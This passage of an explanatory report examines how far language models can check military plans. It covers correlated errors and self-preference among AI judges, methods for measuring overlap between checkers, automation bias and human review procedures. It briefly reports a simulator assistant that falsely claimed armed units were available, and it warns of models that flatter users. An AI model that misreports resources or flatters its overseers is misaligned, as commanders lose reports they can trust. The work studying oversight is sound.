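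*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more careful measure of similarity. Like kappa, it removes the agreement expected by chance, which would otherwise make accurate models look alike. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

They used it to test nine judges on 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without giving the judges an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same developer, as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version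 (41 percent, against 51 percent for Llama). Self-preference is thus partly a case of a wider preference for similar models, and choosing a judge from a different developer does not necessarily remove that wider preference.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions. The researchers note that their evidence is limited to multiple-choice questions and does not establish a cause.

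The closest evidence on models checking other models' work comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 37 open models answered questions in nine subjects and judged one another's answers. Models were more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, and strong models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Checkers from other model families helped most.

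Checking also helped more with logic and mathematics than with factual recall, because a model needs the same knowledge to check a fact as to supply it. A second model is therefore more likely to detect inconsistent times in a crossing timetable than an overstated range for an enemy gun.

### Whether stronger models err more alike

The models in those studies are now old. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different developer, on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Each model was right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Five small open models were right on only 66 percent, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between the leading models' errors and the small models' errors was 0.07.

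If a headquarters' drafting model is right 92 percent of the time, the first formula and these averages imply that a second leading model would catch about 40 percent of its mistakes and wrongly dispute 4 percent of its correct answers. A small open model would catch about 55 percent of the mistakes but dispute a third of the correct answers, and few staffs have time for that many false alarms. Adding the small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3 percent).

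Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the correlation between strong models' errors. Where the key is wrong, every correct answer counts as an error, so strong models appear to fail together. Suppose 4 percent of the key is wrong, and two models each err independently on 4 percent of the pairs. Both will score about 92 percent, and their apparent errors will correlate at about 0.46, even though the models share no real mistakes beyond chance. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists a faulty key among the possible causes of the shared errors it found on estimation questions.

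Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10 percent of the answers in their key barely changed the correlation among the small models. But small models make so many errors that a few more hardly matter, so this is only weak evidence that mistakes in the key would have little effect on the correlation among the leading models.

In some tests, however, stronger models were less alike. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested models on everyday questions with a hidden catch. Weaker open models failed in the most similar ways, and the five least similar pairs all included Claude Opus 4.7. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.90 among most of its models, but only 0.12 between its two best performers, Claude and Gemini.

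Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the opposite for Claude and Gemini. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and versions of Claude and Gemini had the most closely correlated errors, at 0.60. A correlation measured on one task with one set of versions therefore doesn't reliably predict the correlation on another task, so a headquarters would need to measure it for its own models and tasks.

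The nine judges in Kohli's study had an average correlation of 0.39 over 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96. The majority was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Giving more weight to better judges closed very little of that gap. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.02 percent for independent judges, so a commander should not treat a panel's unanimous approval as near-certainty.

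Much of a plan consists of predictions, where the overlap in models' errors may be worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that level, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 models with independent errors. Any forecasters will share some error when something unlikely happens, but the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

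### Where the shared mistakes come from

Changing the checking model removes some causes of shared error and leaves others untouched. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the two models share | Example | Does another developer's model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text and doctrine | Both learned an outdated bridge rating from the same manual | Only if its training text differs on that point |
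| Developer | The developer trained both to prefer cautious timetables | Yes |
| Instruction | The instruction never mentions weather, so neither model checks the wind | No. The staff has to change the instruction |
| Intelligence report | The report places the enemy reserve where it was three weeks ago | No. The staff has to supply other information |
| Serving system | The software cuts off the last annex before any model reads it | Only if it runs on a different system |

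**Training text and doctrine.** Developers rarely publish their training data, so a staff can't look up how much of it two models share. Both were probably trained on the same public field manuals, histories and commentary. If most published writing about an enemy reflects an assumption that its reserves move slowly, two models from rival companies may well reproduce that assumption.

The benefit of using models from different developers varies between tests. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Kohli's figures were much closer, at about 0.44 and 0.39. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies were as closely correlated as judges from the same one. Using different developers is still sensible, since it also reduces self-preference,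 but it does not guarantee that the models will make different errors.

**Instruction.** Rewording an instruction barely changes how many judges a panel is worth. When Kohli changed the wording, the order of the options and the randomness setting, the panel was still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 judges. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered that to 1.94. In *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations of model and instruction were worth about 2.6 votes. But those instructions all asked for the same judgement, so the result does not show whether asking a different question would help.

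A checking model that reads the same outdated intelligence report as the drafting model cannot detect that it is outdated. Suppose that 4 of the drafter's 10 errors come from the report and that the checker independently misses 20 percent of the others. It misses all 4 and about 1 of the other 6, so about 5 errors remain, compared with 2 if it had missed 20 percent of all 10. A perfect reasoner with the same documents would still miss the 4. The panel studies can't measure this problem, because every model in them judged the same material and the researchers held the correct answers. If the key assumptions check also requires the date of every source, the checker can at least point out that the report is three weeks old.

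A headquarters usually uses one piece of software to find documents, convert them to text and send them to all its models. If that software drops a table or misreads a grid reference, every model receives the same faulty text. An officer can test for this by placing a harmless marked sentence in each annex and asking every model to quote it.

### Measuring the overlap and choosing a checker

A staff that has built a set of planted faults to test its critics can use the same set to measure how far two models' misses overlap:

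1. Run the drafting model as a critic in a fresh session, then run each candidate checker on the same plans with the same instruction. Run every model at least twice.
2. Have an officer who does not know which model wrote which findings record, for each fault, whether the model found it.
3. For each pair of models, count the faults that both found (*a*), that only the first found (*b*), that only the second found (*c*) and that neither found (*d*).
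4. Calculate φ = (ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)).
5. Count the faults that each candidate adds to those the drafting model found, and compare this with what a second run of the drafting model adds.

The last comparison matters because a second run of the same model is the cheapest alternative. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a useful layout for the results. It counts a planted defect as found only if the model caught it in at least two of three runs, then reports the overlap in defects found for every pair of developers.

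In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reports how many of 150 planted errors two models found in 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. The same Claude model, in a fresh session, found 56 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35, Claude alone found 21, GPT-5.4 alone found 29, and neither found 65. These counts give φ = (35 × 65 − 21 × 29) / √(56 × 94 × 64 × 86) = 0.31. A second Claude review found 8 errors that the first had missed, whereas the GPT-5.4 review found 29.

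GPT-5.4's strength may explain much of that gain. On the 29 documents where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews together found 76 of 145 errors, while one GPT-5.4 review and one Claude review found 82, a difference that could be chance. Song also could not check the Claude records against the model's original output, and the program that matched findings to errors searched for Korean keywords, although Claude often answered in English. Claude's first review also found far more errors than its other two, which found 37 and 29.

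In an invented example, the drafting model finds 24 of 40 planted faults, and the staff has two candidates for the second check:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found alone | 26 | 20 |
| Faults that the drafting model also found | 22 | 13 |
| Faults added | 4 | 7 |
| Faults that both it and the drafting model missed | 12 | 9 |
| φ with the drafting model | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Candidate A scores higher alone, but candidate B is the better second check because B and the drafting model together find 31 faults, compared with 28 for A and the drafting model. The staff should also consider how serious the additional faults are and count each candidate's false alarms.

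Forty faults are too few for a confident choice. B's φ of 0.10 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, and the difference between 4 and 7 added faults could easily be due to chance. Kohli's estimate of a panel's value became stable only at 200 to 300 items.

Turkmen and colleagues tested the same principle with 12 models on true-or-false medical questions. Choosing the five most accurate models gave an error rate of 17.0 percent, partly because four of the first picks came from OpenAI. Adding at each step the model that contributed the most new information gave an only slightly lower rate, 16.3 percent. A third method, which penalised any resemblance between models' answers, brought in weak models and levelled off at about 17.3 percent.

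Staff using a panel of judges should check the correlation between each pair of judges as well as the average. Hossain and colleagues altered the key so that a group of judges with the same bias failed together. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

Planted faults show whether two critics overlook the same things, but not whether a candidate shares the mistakes that the drafting model makes when it writes. To test that, the staff can take its file of real errors from earlier drafts and measure the share that the candidate catches. It can't calculate φ on this file, because the drafter was wrong every time. The file is also incomplete, since it contains only errors that somebody noticed.

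### A second model, new information, software or a person

A headquarters with time for one more check has four main options. They remove different causes of shared error:

| Second check | What it can catch | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | Gaps in the drafting model's knowledge and reasoning | Errors in common training text and shared documents |
| Different information | Outdated or false reports | Errors in reasoning, if the same model reads it |
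| Software | Wrong sums, times and loads | Wrong input data, and anything without a written rule |
| A person | Unwritten assumptions and recent local knowledge | Assumptions that the whole command shares |

**Another developer's model** is quick to try if the network has one. Song's results suggest it may be more useful for prose than for code. On the tutorials, all six arrangements with an outside model beat all four in which Claude reviewed its own work, but on the programs Claude did best. An outside model also has its own gaps. Among the false alarms that Song traced to a reviewer's training, the most common type was an objection that some feature or tool did not exist. A checker trained before a new missile entered service could likewise object that the missile does not exist.

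Only different information can remedy a bad report, and using it does not require a second model. The staff can give the same model last night's drone imagery, or a report from a source that did not contribute to the first one, and ask which of the plan's assumptions the new information contradicts. The sources must be separate. Two intelligence summaries based on the same intercepted message count as one source, and the formula for panels of graders applies to sources too.

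Software makes mistakes for different reasons than a language model does. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review computer-chip designs, recommends combining different models or settling their disagreements by simulation, rather than running one model again. Simulations can also be wrong. In that test, errors in the simulated results used as the answer key made the models appear to have a blind spot that they did not have.

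A human checker probably differs most from the drafting model. *PROBE* (2026) had ten models search whole software projects for bugs and compared the results with the bugs that human maintainers had fixed. The best model found only 20.8 percent of the bugs the maintainers had fixed. Most of the models' other findings were also real bugs, but they tended to be local faults such as wrong arithmetic, while people had more often fixed incomplete handling of input and faults in the parts that other programs use. Maintainers fix what users complain about, so some of the difference reflects people's priorities rather than their ability to find bugs.

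People's errors overlap as well. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same sentences were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same material. The errors of officers who trained at the same schools and read the same morning briefing may overlap more than that. To find out whether the enemy can open the dam above the crossing, the staff would do better to ask an engineer who has worked on that river than another planner from the same headquarters.

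## Dividing the review between models and people

Officers and models tend to miss different faults, so a headquarters can catch more of them by using both. How many more depends largely on which reviews the plan first and what happens when their findings conflict.

### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose an invented headquarters has 100 plans to review, and an officer takes an hour to read one.

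| Division of work | Officer time | Typical failure | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model screens, and officers read only the plans it flags | 10 hours if it flags 10 plans | Officers never see the bad plans that the model passed | In an audit of passed plans, or in the field |
| The model lists faults, and officers decide | About 100 hours, or more | Officers check the model's points and stop looking for their own | Officers add hardly any findings to the model's |
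| Officers review first, then see the model's findings | More than 100 hours | Officers defend the verdict they have already given | Verdicts almost never change, even when the model has found a planted fault |
| The model replaces the review board | None | Nobody catches what the model misses, and nobody answers for the approval | In the field |

Screening saves a great deal of time, but its mistakes go unnoticed. The lenient grader in the earlier example caught 30 percent of unsound plans, so it would pass 14 bad plans that no officer had read.

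How much it matters if the model discards a sound plan depends on what the plans are for. If software has written forty drafts for one river crossing, the commander needs only a few good ones, so the staff can let the model discard drafts freely as long as an officer reads every draft it keeps. But if the 100 plans are for 100 different missions, discarding a sound one leaves a mission without a plan.

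Having officers decide on a critic's findings is meant to improve the review, and it may not save any time. The critic in the river-crossing example made 15 findings. At four minutes each, deciding on them would take the hour that the officer would have spent reading the plan, and the officer would still have to read the plan to notice what the critic missed.

### What people do with a machine's advice

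*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when that advice is reliable. Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission), and using a model to screen plans encourages the second kind of error.

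Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as its tail shape. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures include changes after good advice, so they measure reliance rather than error. Still, a short course on AI might make officers rely on it more at first, until longer experience makes them more careful.

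Future officers did better than civilians on the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases and the public in 18.2 percent. (The paper's headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, also count trials in which the AI was right.)

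In the same study, Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure is hard to interpret. They write that they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer. Yet 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and 44 percent of those rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 trials, almost exactly the 516 they counted. The count therefore probably includes cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer. The researchers also say that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in the first answer.

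The cadets could also check the advice against a picture guide, but officers have no such reference for whether the enemy will open a dam. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Its results are therefore encouraging about officers who weigh a critic's findings, but provide little evidence about officers who rely on a model to choose which plans they read.

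Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and 4.6 percent of the time when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the public. A headquarters should therefore give reviewers the model's measured catch rate along with its findings. However, a high catch rate can also make automation bias more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

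Seeing the model's answer early can also narrow what people consider. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team asked a model based on GPT-4o for a plan. The plan ignored resource limits. The team noticed about thirty minutes into play, but one member still deferred to the model, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that this is one anecdote, but it is a reason to have officers write down their own view before they see the model's.

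The best evidence for having people review before the model does comes from academic publishing. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomised experiment at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in which a model gave optional feedback on 20,000 reviews that people had already written. About 27 percent of reviewers revised theirs. The revised reviews were 80 words longer and judges found them more informative, but this does not prove that the reviewers' verdicts were more accurate. The paper also reports another study, in which AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. If the same effect occurred with military plans, a lenient model could make the officers who use it more lenient too.

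Research on groups gives mixed support for using a model as devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people assigned the role often argue weakly for views they do not hold. It cites an experiment in which a language model playing the role improved groups' predictions of risk under some conditions. *Who Does What?* (2026), probably describing the same experiment, reports that the model did little to help groups use AI advice well when it was meant mainly to oppose the majority. Participants tended to treat it as a person, which may have made them feel challenged and less willing to discuss the question.

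A devil's advocate may still help junior officers who hesitate to contradict a colonel. In the group experiment in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said that the model made them feel less alone in disagreeing: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member doubted that it was worth the mental effort. A staff would probably do better to have the model attack a particular assumption than oppose whatever the group prefers.

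### A brigade at Fort Polk and a simulated guard post

Three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, give the most detailed account of a staff using these tools under pressure. During a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, their brigade wrote three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, which they say is much faster than most brigades. One tool pulled the tasks and deadlines out of the division's order. Another turned a planner's twenty-minute spoken description of the operation into a first draft within half an hour. The commander and his planners still developed the courses of action by hand.

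The brigade also used a model as a kind of critic. Its executive officer had the model write pointed questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early, then put them to the staff at a planning meeting. This form of critique takes little staff time, because even a pointless question needs only a short answer. The captains call it their most underappreciated use of AI.

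The tools' drafts contained wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that mark a force's progress), invented map features and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains write that the section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the output as validated. But the captains took part in the rotation themselves, had no comparison brigade and did not publish a count of errors. Their account would also omit any error that nobody noticed. The captains recommend naming a person to validate each type of document before introducing AI, and they think a brigade that skips this step is worse off than one with no AI at all.

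*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator trial with less favourable results. The researchers worked for the simulation company CAE and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, protected a simulated site using a drone, a patrol boat, guards and an emergency vehicle. In half the sessions, an assistant built on OpenAI models suggested the next step and answered questions.

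In busy sessions with 14 threats, participants investigated 84 percent of the threats without the assistant and 67 percent with it, or about two fewer threats. Eye tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and about 25 percent less time watching the simulation, which may explain the drop. Participants did not resolve a larger share of threats or respond faster with the assistant, although the researchers found most of its suggestions credible. The assistant also produced false information about resources, including a message to one participant that more armed units were available when there was only one.

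Officers reviewing a written plan have more time than someone guarding a gate, and they know the work better than these participants did. Price and colleagues also point out that the task was simple and the assistant's messages were wordy. Their result is mainly a reason not to send a stream of findings to officers who are running an operation.

### Should a headquarters cut its human reviewers?

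Richards and Arrington would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates and takes responsibility for it. Smaller staffs can spread out and are harder for an enemy to detect. Experience at Fort Polk partly supports their proposal, since the tools took over clerical work and left more time for judgement. But the section chiefs recognised a false unit name because they knew the units. If officers no longer assemble the information, fewer of them may know it well enough to notice a mistake.

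Richards and Arrington recognise a related risk, that a small staff can't absorb the loss of a section chief or a network link. They propose that the Pentagon first test the idea in one headquarters. That seems right, because the captains do not describe cutting anyone from their staff, so we can't tell from their experience whether a smaller staff would have caught the same errors.

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) worry more about losing safeguards. They agree that the Pentagon's removal of many administrative barriers to AI was overdue, but argue that it has not built the capacity to test what it adopts. In May 2025 the defence secretary cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Yet a January 2026 strategy requires the department to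 adopt leading models within 30 days of release.

Kane and Chaudhry fear that human review will become a formality when machines produce recommendations faster than people can assess them. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three aircrew. The crews of the batteries had learned to trust the automatic mode. They also cite an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender. That example is weaker, because the Israeli military disputes parts of the report and Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong.

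The cadet experiment suggests that trained people can resist bad advice even when they have only seconds to look at each aircraft. But each cadet judged only ten aircraft, so the warning applies most strongly to a headquarters that lets the number of machine-written plans grow without adding time or people to check them.

Others see the human staff as the greater problem. An article in Asia Times argues that headquarters have grown so large that coordinating them is a "nightmare", and that AI agents could make staffs both smaller and more effective. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on experience as a staff officer in the Pentagon and the White House to criticise "yes men" and decisions that never get out of committee. Canter recommends using a model as a dedicated devil's advocate. Gerber notes that many commands no longer have a standing red team.

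An imperfect model could well be an improvement on a rushed reading by deferential colleagues, depending on what the officers do once they have it. Suppose that 20 of 100 invented plans are unsound, officers skimming them catch 8, and the model catches 6.

| Who reviews the plans | Unsound plans that get through |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 |
| The model alone | 14 |
| Officers alone | 12 |
| Officers and the model, if their misses are independent | About 8 |

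The model stops six bad plans in a headquarters that had no review. Where officers already read the plans, it stops about four that they would have missed. But if the officers stop reading because they have the model, more bad plans get through than before it was added. A model can also become another yes man. Canter warns of models that flatter their users, and the simulator assistant that agreed to send armed units it did not have is a small example.

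### What a score cannot carry

Commanders remain responsible for their decisions when a model has scored the plan. If the river crossing fails and 200 soldiers die, the commander has to explain why the risk was worth taking, and a score of 82 from the model doesn't explain that. The captains at Fort Polk never used AI to set the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. A plan with a poor score may still be the right choice if the division will lose the battle unless somebody crosses tonight. Only a person with authority over both the brigade and the mission can decide to risk one for the other.

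Legal review also needs a responsible person. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US targeting doctrine requires staff to positively identify a target, estimate civilian harm and weigh it against military necessity, and obtain a legal review before a commander approves a strike. A model can find the paragraphs that raise legal questions and check them against a list. But even with an expert checklist, WARBENCH's graders missed about 16 percent of the violations in a small sample, so a lawyer should still read any plan that a model passes.

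Some of the knowledge a review needs isn't in the documents. In another War College exercise, students wrote US policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyberattack, and none of them mentioned Taiwan. The model assisting them didn't either, because Taiwan wasn't in the scenario or the students' papers, but the lead instructor noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent, but one exercise with a 2024 model can't prove that. Taiwan was surely in the model's training data, and asking which other countries the proposals had ignored might have been enough for the model to mention it. Since the students missed it too, the exercise supports using an experienced outsider more than it supports using people in general.

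In a brigade, unwritten knowledge might include that one battalion's commander took over last week, or that its drivers have not slept for two days. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) lists morale, leadership, cohesion and the enemy's reaction among the factors that are hard to measure. The staff can write some of this down for the model, but officers may be reluctant to put doubts about a colleague in writing.

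People also change their behaviour to get a good score. In Vietnam, the US military measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units exaggerated their counts to please their superiors. Gallitelli cites a later study in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. If a headquarters rewards planners for high grades, they will learn what the grader scores highly, and the grades will become a less reliable measure of whether the plans would work.

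### A procedure for reviewing plans

A headquarters can combine these precautions in one procedure. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on military plans, so the first months should count as a trial.

1. Ordinary software checks fuel, loads and times. An officer who did not write the plan reads it and records a verdict and the main objections.
2. The officer then opens the model's findings, each with its evidence, along with the model's latest catch rate.
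3. The officer accepts each finding, sends it to a specialist, or sets it aside with a written reason.
4. The commander sees every serious finding that the staff has set aside, before approving the plan.
5. A lawyer reviews the plan whatever the model's verdict, and a named officer signs for the review.

The written reason is Gerber's rule, borrowed from intelligence analysis. Gerber would also make the findings a required part of the commander's decision, because optional briefings are easy to ignore. The rule makes it harder to dismiss a sound objection out of habit, but only if the reasons have some content. In this invented record, two officers set aside the same finding:

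| | Poor entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The plan assumes that the river stays low, but the enemy holds a dam upstream | The same |
| Reason for setting it aside | "Unlikely" | "Last night's imagery shows that the dam's gates are destroyed and the reservoir is nearly empty" |
| What would reopen it | Nothing stated | Any rise in the river, or signs of repair work at the dam |
| Who decided | "Staff" | The brigade engineer, by name |

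If a large backlog forces the headquarters to screen plans instead, officers should audit a random sample of those the model passed, without seeing the model's scores. Suppose the model passes 90 plans and officers draw 10. If 14 of the 90 are unsound, the sample has an 83 percent chance of including at least one. If only 3 are unsound, the chance is 30 percent.

An audit that finds no faults in 10 plans the model passed is weak evidence, since as many as a quarter of the plans it passes could still be unsound. A staff would need about 60 clean plans, which it could collect over several months, to be 95 percent confident that the unsound share is below 5 percent. Auditors can miss faults too, so they should also review some of the plans with planted faults that are used to test the model. This may also keep officers alert when the model is usually right.

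The headquarters should decide in advance when to stop using the model, because a staff that depends on it will be reluctant to do so later. Sensible conditions include:

- The developer changes the model, and the staff has not yet re-scored its fixed set of plans.
- An audit finds that the model passed a plan with a fault that could have lost the mission.
- The catch rate on planted faults falls below a limit that the commander has set.
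- Officers accept or set aside nearly every finding, or spend only seconds on each.
- The mission, the enemy or the type of plan differs greatly from those in the tests.

An officer outside the planning team should have the authority to suspend the model. If the model is suspended, people should review the plans it recently passed, which requires enough officers who can still review plans without it. The captains at Fort Polk advise staffs to assume that connections will fail and to rehearse planning without their AI tools. The same rehearsal would show whether a headquarters can still review a plan by hand.
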